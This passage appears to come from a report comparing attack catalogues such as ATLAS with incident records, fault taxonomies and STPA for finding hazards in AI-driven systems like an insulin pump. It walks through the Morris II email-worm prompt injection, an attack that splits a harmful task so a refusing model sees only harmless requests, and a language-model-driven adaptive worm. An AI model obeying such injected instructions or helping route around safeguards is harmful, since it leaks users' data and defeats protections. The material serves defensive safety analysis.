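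Human approval can have the same effect. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how a job shared among five agents can turn one decision into five approval requests. Suppose the warehouse's reviewer handles 360 jobs in an eight-hour shift, or one every 80 seconds. After an accident, the company requires approval at every agent's step, which raises the load to 1,800 requests. At that load, the reviewer in the earlier example missed 55% of dangerous requests instead of 5%.

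The extra requests do give the reviewer more chances to notice a problem. If the danger is visible in all five requests and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So at best, the five hurried checks are about as good as the one careful check they replaced. If the danger is visible in only one request, the new rule makes a miss 11 times as likely.

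Nguyen and colleagues add that an approval screen may show one agent's general purpose while hiding what the other agents will do to achieve it. Their examples are plausible descriptions drafted with the help of AI, and include no measurements of how often people approve the wrong thing.

### Too many combinations to list

Interaction hazards are hard to catalogue because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

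| | Single items | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system with 10 components | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| A system with 20 components | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS release 2026.07 | 178 | 15,753 | 924,176 |

An engineer who spent an hour on each item could examine ten components in ten hours, but would need another 165 hours to examine every pair and triple of them. A catalogue with an entry for every pair of techniques would be too long for MITRE to publish or for anyone to read.

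Most of these combinations do not matter. An engineer can narrow them down by starting with a hazard, such as a forklift moving too fast near a person, and examining only the combinations that could produce it. This works better than checking only the connections on the wiring diagram. Those connections are a reasonable place to start because there are few of them. Ten components in a line, each passing data to the next, have only nine directly connected pairs. But checking only these would miss Uber's two radars, which interfered through the air, a pair of detectors with a common base model, and two agents that compete for one reviewer's attention.

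### Evidence from groups of AI agents

Interaction hazards are worth looking for in groups of agents, because agents exchange instructions as well as data. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, against 193 threats to such groups. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, where an agent can act differently each time it gets the same request. They averaged 1.231 in this area on a three-point scale, and the team had expected at least 2.

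The paper also states that no framework covers the majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% figure. A possible explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and coverage is the average score divided by 3. The leading framework would then have averaged 1.96, just below the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still have scored 33%.

The choice of threats probably lowered the scores too. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and its instructions required it to explain how each differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, including those in NIST's publications. A list designed to avoid familiar risks will make existing guidance look incomplete. The study is fair evidence that the frameworks have gaps where agents interact, but its percentages are a poor measure of their size.

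A demonstration called Morris II provides a more concrete example. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that a prompt could spread between AI email assistants, much as the original Morris worm spread between computers in 1988. The assistants search past emails for relevant material before they draft a reply. The attack works in four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant, which stores it with the recipient's other messages.
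2. The recipient later gets an email on a related subject, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's message as background.
3. The assistant follows the instructions, copying them into its reply along with private information such as email addresses.
4. The next recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can start again.

Storing, retrieving and sending emails are all normal functions. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email is itself a weakness, so the hazard does not come only from the interaction between components, but the prompt could not spread without the other functions. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked.

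ATLAS has a case study of Morris II and lists LLM Prompt Self-Replication as a technique, so an interaction between components can enter the catalogue once somebody has turned it into an attack.

Some interactions between components can cause harm without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss per rewrite was about 6%, which might look tolerable in a test of one agent. A chain of warehouse agents that summarise each other's safety notes could lose a warning in the same way.

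Jones and colleagues combined two models to write vulnerable code. They used Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but refused harmful requests, and a jailbroken Llama 2 that complied with them but was less capable. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the combination succeeded 43% of the time. The stronger model received only requests that looked harmless, so the attack could work without its safeguards failing.

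These models are all old, so the exact rates are out of date. Newer agents may coordinate better, but they also act faster and have more access. Hammond and colleagues' complaint that developers test AI systems in isolation does not depend on these rates.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by exploiting a combination of weaknesses in people, computers and an AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report, which traces the attack back five months.

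| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool | Information about the team and its members' roles |
| September | An engineer looking for a new job downloaded a coding test from a fictitious employer | Control of the engineer's computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools | Control of two wallet developers' computers |
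| 29 October | They used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script | Access to the service that signs transfers |

The attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The title of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, gives too much weight to the first step, which Binance had partly contained. The engineer had wanted to install an AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but these measures could not remove what the attackers had learned about the team.

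Binance suspended withdrawals, another safeguard that did not match the attack. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the suspension alone could not stop all the transfers. The attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

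Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new part of the attack. The rest of the chain was a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which, he says, required a model.

Segal is probably right about the novelty, since criminals have used fake job interviews for years. The AI tool may still have been important, because it helped the attackers get from an engineer's computer to those of two wallet developers. The public accounts do not explain exactly how it helped, or whether the attackers could have got there without it. The broad permission was also a misconfiguration, so the theft was not purely an interaction hazard.

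It still illustrates the trouble with assessing one component at a time. An assessor might have rated the AI tool as low risk because only employees could use it, and the job-hunting engineer's computer as low risk because few engineers had direct access to the wallets. Each rating would have been right only if the other component was safe.

Segal also notes that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He says he has no information on whether Binance had this problem. At other companies, though, the reporting procedure and employees' ordinary wish for privacy could together delay a warning. He suggests promising in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

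### What recorded attack chains can show

ATLAS lists individual techniques, and its case studies also record the order in which attackers used them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) likewise treats prompt injections as the start of attacks with several stages, and counts five stages in the calendar invitation attack on Google's assistant. These sequences show that a minor weakness can matter because of what it leads to.

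But recorded chains show only paths that somebody has already taken. A case study with eight different techniques contains 28 pairs. Even if all 68 case studies were that long and no two shared a pair, they would cover 1,904 pairs, or 12% of the possible total. Most of the other 88% are probably useless to an attacker, but the catalogue has no way to indicate which of them would work in a particular warehouse.

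Future attacks may also resemble earlier ones less. A conventional computer worm carries a fixed set of methods. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm, tested in a contained virtual network, that uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it reaches and to revise its approach if the first attempt fails. Two outbreaks of such a worm could involve quite different chains of events.

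A recorded chain is more useful if the engineer replaces its steps with local equivalents. In the Binance chain, the fake employer could become a maintenance contractor with an infected laptop, and the internal AI tool could become the agent that plans the forklifts' routes. If the new chain reaches the speed controller, the engineer has found a causal scenario that no catalogue contains. This method will not find the forklift's extra 0.05 seconds of delay, because no attacker is involved. Somebody has to add up the three suppliers' limits to find it.

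## Combining catalogues with incident data, failure taxonomies and system analysis

An engineer can add up three suppliers' delays in a minute but must first think of doing it, and nothing in ATLAS suggests the calculation. Other sources can prompt such checks, though each has its own omissions.

| Source | What it adds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attacks that the team has never heard of | Harm that involves no attacker |
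| Incident databases built on news | Harm that has already happened, whatever caused it | Failures that no journalist heard about |
| Regulators' records | Faults in devices that people use | New kinds of device, and faults that nobody reported |
| Fault taxonomies | Mistakes that developers make when they build and train models | What a mistake does to the rest of the machine |
| STPA | Unsafe behaviour specific to one system | Whatever the analysts left out of their model of it |

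### Records of harm and lists of faults

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors rely heavily on news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that searches the news automatically. Both complement ATLAS by including failures that no attacker caused. But they are not independent sources, because both depend on the press. For example, both will probably include the cloning of a politician's voice but miss a model's gradual drift.

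Mitra and colleagues describe two FDA databases on medical devices. One covers recalls since November 2002, and the other covers adverse events, which include malfunctions as well as injuries and deaths. Manufacturers, hospitals and volunteers supply the reports. In one study they cite, over 80% of the events involving devices with machine learning were data acquisition problems, in which the device received no data or the wrong data. An engineer who had read only research on fooling models would probably examine the model before checking how the device gets its data.

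These records are hard to search because the useful details are in free text spread across millions of entries. They can still help engineers study deliberate attacks. *KnowSafe* (2023), a study of automated insulin systems, lists FDA recalls beside the effects an attacker might cause, such as stopping the insulin or changing the dose. A recall gives engineers a real case of such an effect to study, even if no attacker has ever caused it.

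Fault taxonomies classify the mistakes developers make. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2020) draws on 1,059 items from GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Its categories include faults in a model's structure, inputs and training. This material predates AI agents and probably underrepresents silent faults, because developers are more likely to ask for help when a program crashes than when a model trains on badly prepared data without raising an error.

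Newer taxonomies cover more but give less detail. Huwyler's has nine domains and about 50 narrower threats, including a change in data from an upstream supplier. An engineer working on an insulin system should use that entry to ask what happens if the manufacturer changes how the sensor smooths its readings. The answer depends on the dosing software, so it has to come from an analysis of the whole system.

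### STPA on an insulin system

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system for managing diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone. A model in the cloud predicts how much insulin the patient needs. The phone then sends the dose to a pump, as in the example here, or displays it so that the patient can inject it.

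Analysts start with the losses, chiefly the patient's death or lasting injury. They then identify the hazards, and even at this step competent analysts can differ. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) names two hazards, too much insulin and too little. *KnowSafe* defines the hazardous states as blood glucose below 70 or above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The glucose definition is easier to measure, but the insulin definition gives an earlier warning, because insulin takes time to act and a patient who has just received too much can still eat some sugar.

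The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls the system and what information each controller uses. As a table, it might look like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sets the target glucose level and the largest permitted dose | Reports from the app |
| Dosing software | Tells the pump how much insulin to deliver and when | Sensor readings, the model's prediction, the pump's confirmations |
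| Pump | Delivers insulin | Its own motor and reservoir |
| Patient | Enters meals, eats sugar, stops the pump | The app's display and alarms, and physical symptoms |

One product may need more than one diagram. According to Mitra and colleagues, the model in the insulin app d-Nav can run in the cloud or on the patient's phone. A broken internet connection would matter much more when the model runs in the cloud.

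The analysts then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in each of STPA's four ways. For the command to deliver insulin, they might write:

| Type | When it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | Glucose is above target and rising, and little insulin is still active in the body | Too little insulin |
| The software gives the command | Glucose is already falling quickly | Too much |
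| The command comes at the wrong time | The dose for a meal arrives two hours after it | Too little, then too much |
| Delivery lasts too long | The pump continues after glucose has reached the target | Too much |

Whether a dose is safe depends on the conditions in the middle column. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* defines these conditions precisely, using the glucose level, the insulin still active, and whether each is rising or falling, so software can check them while the pump is running.

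*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed a similar system, in which a learning agent sets the doses. It considered four control actions and found 17 ways they could be unsafe.

### From an unsafe command to its causes

The last step is to find causal scenarios for each unsafe command. A simplified dosing rule shows how different they can be:

Dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

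As an illustration, suppose the target is 120 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and no insulin from earlier doses is still active. If the true level is 200 mg/dL, the rule gives 1.6 units, which brings the patient down to 120.

Suppose the true level is 140 but the reading is 200. The patient needs 0.4 units and gets 1.6, which lowers their glucose to 60. An attacker on the home network could cause the false reading, and so could sugar on the patient's finger during a blood test. Before a large dose, the software could help in both cases by requiring a second reading from a clean finger, entered by hand so that it does not cross the network.

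In the next scenario, the glucose reading is correct at 200. The software orders 1.6 units and the pump delivers them, but the pump's confirmation gets lost. The software treats the order as undelivered and sends it again. The patient receives 3.2 units, and their glucose falls to 40. The pump delivered what was ordered, and resending an unconfirmed message is normal practice in software. To prevent the overdose, the designers could number each order and have the pump reject any number it has already used.

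That rule is a constraint, a condition that the system must enforce to stay out of the hazardous state. STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, uses the same steps but adds attackers to the possible causes. An order number would then not be enough, because an attacker could send a false order with a new number, so each order would also need a signature.

### Which source would suggest each scenario

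The table below lists ten ways the insulin system could give a wrong dose. The marks are judgements about which of these a competent team would think of when using each source, and other engineers might change some of them. One scenario assumes the app can estimate the carbohydrates in a meal from a restaurant menu.

| Scenario | ATLAS | Incident records | Fault taxonomy | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
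| An attacker on the home network replaces the readings | Partly | No | No | Yes, if it includes attackers |
| An attacker poisons the training data so that one pattern of readings produces a large dose | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Hidden text in a menu changes the carbohydrate estimate | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Sugar on a finger raises the reading | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The software repeats an order after losing the confirmation | No | Partly | No | Yes |
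| A nurse injects insulin that the software does not know about | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| The patient silences the low-glucose alarm after many false ones | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training penalised high glucose much more than low glucose | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| The app scales the model's inputs differently from the training software | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| The sensor's supplier changes how it smooths readings | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

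STPA gets a mark in every row, but half of its marks are only "partly". In those rows, the analysis would lead the team to ask why the dose was wrong, but the team might not know enough to answer. For example, someone who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to suspect the menu. In the training cases, the team would also have to include the developers' work, which analysts often leave out, in the control structure.

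### Checking the causes against the catalogue

Using ATLAS after this analysis makes sense because a team that starts with a list of attacks will probably keep thinking of attacks, and may never consider the nurse. Once the team has written down the unsafe commands, it can check whether each catalogue entry could cause any of them. Checking the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in release 2026.07 would take about six hours at two minutes each.

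Some entries will describe a cause that the team missed, such as the hidden text. Others may lead to a hazard only indirectly. Stealing a copy of the model does not change anybody's dose, but the thief could experiment on the copy to find readings that produce an overdose. The team should therefore ask what each attack makes possible before dismissing it.

The check can also show that the control structure is too small. If the team can't place data poisoning anywhere on the diagram, it has probably left out model training and should redraw the diagram. A team with no security expertise might do better to skim the catalogue's tactics before drawing anything, though it may then focus too much on attackers.

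### Whether system analysis finds more

Hallajiyan and colleagues tested STPA-Sec on d-Nav and four other devices that the FDA has cleared. The other four measure bone density, detect diabetic eye disease, assess embryos, and monitor pulse and breathing by video. The team built a tool, SAMD, that reads a device's documents and looks up known weaknesses in the equipment connected to it. A language model then describes how an attacker could use each weakness to feed false data to the device's model.

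| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Technologies named in the documents | SAMD found all 30 |
| Records of known weaknesses retrieved | 165 |
| Records that SAMD selected as relevant | 57 |
| Selected records that the researchers confirmed | 36 |
| Attack scenarios that two other language models judged fully correct | About 32 of 36 |

The reported scenario accuracy of 95.3% is an average over the five devices, one of which had only a single scenario. The eye-disease detector had 17 scenarios and scored 76.5%. If every scenario counts equally, the accuracy is about 89%.

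The researchers checked a random 22 of the 108 records SAMD had rejected and found none relevant. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that as many as 12 of the 108 could still have been relevant. SAMD also retrieved only the ten newest records for each technology. Hospitals often keep old equipment, so an older weakness could be just as dangerous.

SAMD saves a lot of time. The researchers estimate that a person would need five and a half hours for the eye-disease detector. They report that SAMD takes about three minutes, although the average speeds they give imply nearly nine.

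The SAMD results include no comparison with ATLAS or with an unaided team, so they can't show that STPA-Sec finds more than a catalogue does. SAMD also takes its data on known weaknesses from a public list that MITRE maintains and the usual steps of an attack from ATT&CK, so it is better evidence that catalogues and system analysis work well together.

Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in use, so the other 29 would probably have missed a badly designed training reward. They proposed DeepSTPA, which extends STPA to cover the development stages and the layers inside the model. They applied it to an automatic braking system and found unsafe actions such as an incomplete reward function and wrong training settings.

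The DeepSTPA paper rates its own method as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial", but no independent judges counted the hazards. Analysing a larger diagram will almost certainly identify more unsafe actions, so the more useful result is that the extra ones include mistakes that a diagram of the system in operation could not have shown. The paper also rates DeepSTPA as slower, more costly and more difficult than ordinary STPA.

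In a third study, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could carry out part of STPA. They gave GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft's braking system and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, their term for causal scenarios. People familiar with STPA then marked the model's answers.

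| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row overstates how many scenarios were correct and useful. The prompt included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The markers accepted all 22 as correct and useful, although the system being analysed was an aircraft's brakes. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios were correct and useful, which is close to the results of earlier studies, where about half the output or less was correct. GPT-4o may also have seen the braking system in training, because it was a published example.

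The study measured how many of the model's suggestions were good, but not how many hazards the model missed. None of these studies gave ATLAS to one team and STPA to another and counted what each found in the same machine. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas maintain that STPA finds more causal scenarios than older methods of hazard analysis, but they developed STPA, and those older methods are not attack catalogues. The main argument for adding system analysis to a catalogue is that no list of attacks would contain hazards like the repeated dose.

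### Cost and disagreement

STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At ten minutes each, the scenarios alone would take 53 hours.

Language models can generate long lists of hazards cheaply, but people still need time to review them. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried a modified STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards cost less than $2, but reviewing them at one minute each would take a person more than 19 hours.

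Hong and colleagues used the model to merge similar hazards under human supervision, which reduced the list to 50. Some were worth identifying, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. They warn that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable without such help, but that developers may rely too much on the model's suggestions.

An AI tool for hazard analysis can itself create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one such tool and identified problems including unlogged requests to the model, results attributed to different versions of the model, and a report emailed before anyone had resolved its errors. An engineer who received such a report might wrongly conclude that someone had checked an insulin pump.

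Disagreement between analysts is harder to quantify, but the examples show where it comes from. One source is what counts as a control action. Rismani and colleagues count the sensor's glucose monitoring as one of their four, while many analysts would draw it as feedback. Another is scope. None of their 17 unsafe actions concerned social or ethical risks, which they note was the result within the scope they had set. A team that included the hospital's purchasing decisions might have asked whether the model worked equally well for every group of patients.

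Even experts can miss links between hazards and losses. Raeisdanaei and colleagues compared the links GPT-4o drew with those in Leveson and Thomas's STPA Handbook and found several that the handbook had left out. For example, the handbook listed unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient as a hazard but did not link it to physical injury of a non-patient.

### Estimating what nobody has found

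Differences between analysts can be useful, because the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations, in a method called capture and recapture. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one source finds 30 hazards in the insulin system, another finds 40, and 12 appear in both. The second source found 12 of the first source's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all hazards, its own 40 must be 40% of the total:

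Total = 30 × 40 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different hazards, so about 42 remain unknown. The estimate is imprecise even under ideal conditions, because chance could easily have made the overlap 9 or 15, which would change the estimated total to 133 or 80.

The calculation assumes that finding a hazard with one source does not make it more likely that the other will find it too. Usually it does, because some hazards are simply easier to notice. Suppose the system really has 200 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 150 obscure:

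| | Obvious hazards | Obscure hazards | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| First source finds | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Second source finds | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Expected overlap | 12 | 0.6 | 12.6 |

The formula now gives 30 × 40 / 12.6, or about 95, less than half the true total. The two lists overlap mostly on the obvious hazards, which makes the second source look much more thorough than it is. Two databases built on news reports, or two teams with the same training, would have this problem.

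*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists 48 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents pay for purchases. To test the list, the researchers ran a separate analysis with a language model, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. The five runs produced 124 threat descriptions, which at least partly matched 32 of the 48 threats and included no new ones. The formula for estimating a total from two overlapping lists gives 48 × 32 / 32 = 48, so apparently no threats remained unknown.

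That is hard to believe because the protocol had no complete public deployment at the time. The researchers acknowledge that both analyses used the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties, which may have increased the agreement. They also counted a description as already known if it matched any listed threat, and loose matching makes two lists look more alike. The comparison was still useful because it showed that the second method missed 16 threats. Two outside reviewers, after settling one disagreement, judged all 16 valid and distinct.

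Sources that look for different things cause the opposite error, an overestimate. ATLAS and the FDA's adverse-event reports would share few entries, because one covers attacks and the other mostly accidents. If the same lists of 30 and 40 entries had only four in common, the estimated total would be 300. Foundjem and colleagues drew their 93 threats from several sources, but if they credited each threat to only one, their counts hide any overlap and can't be used for a recapture estimate.

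It is probably best for two teams with different backgrounds to analyse the whole insulin system separately, then agree on what counts as the same hazard before comparing lists. The estimate of how many hazards remain should serve as a warning. If it is 42, the engineers have good reason to continue, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence that they can stop.

### One broad catalogue or several narrow ones

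A single catalogue that covered everything might make some of this work unnecessary. Chang and colleagues argue for one that combines security and safety. They describe existing guidance as fragmented, with each framework covering only part of the problem. Attacks can involve both security and safety, as when someone uses one prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal data. A shared vocabulary would also help engineers, lawyers and managers describe the same incident in the same way.

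Cisco's own framework has 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus separate lists of 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol and 22 to the supply chain. Huwyler makes a similar argument from the perspective of finance and law. His taxonomy links each kind of threat to a kind of business loss, because a company's board wants to know how much money to set aside and engineers talk about gradients.

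Both proposals have trouble with physical harm. Huwyler classifies losses as confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal or reputational, so an insulin overdose would presumably count as a legal loss or as damage to the company's reputation. He also reports that his taxonomy could classify all 133 incidents he reviewed, but broad enough categories can fit almost any incident, and a taxonomy that covers every incident will not necessarily help an engineer find the hazard in a particular pump.

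Broad catalogues are also difficult to organise. Chang and colleagues list each technique under one main objective, but they acknowledge that many serve several. They list avoiding detection under supply chain compromise, although they say it helps with nearly every other objective. An engineer who looked only under the objective that seemed relevant could easily miss it.

The main argument for a narrow catalogue is that its entries can meet a common standard of evidence. For an attack, MITRE can cite a demonstration. Drift does not fit that standard, because everyone knows that it happens and what matters is how fast it makes a particular model worse. If a catalogue included both, a label such as "demonstrated" would be much less informative. A narrow scope also makes omissions easier to interpret. An engineer who knows that ATLAS covers only adversaries will not be reassured to find the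 nurse's injection missing from it.

Chang and colleagues could reply that a catalogue can use different standards of evidence for different sections. That would work and would spare users from finding and comparing several documents. But MITRE's curators already take months to add many attacks, and a wider scope would give them more to review and require experts in radiation, traffic and diabetes.

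Narrow catalogues leave the user to connect the causes to a particular machine, which is the hardest part. A small company may not have 53 hours to spend on loss scenarios. If it makes a chatbot that recommends films, a broad checklist is a reasonable substitute, and a better one than a list of attacks alone. A company that makes insulin pumps has to analyse the whole device anyway, because it can't learn from any catalogue, broad or narrow, what its software does when a confirmation gets lost.
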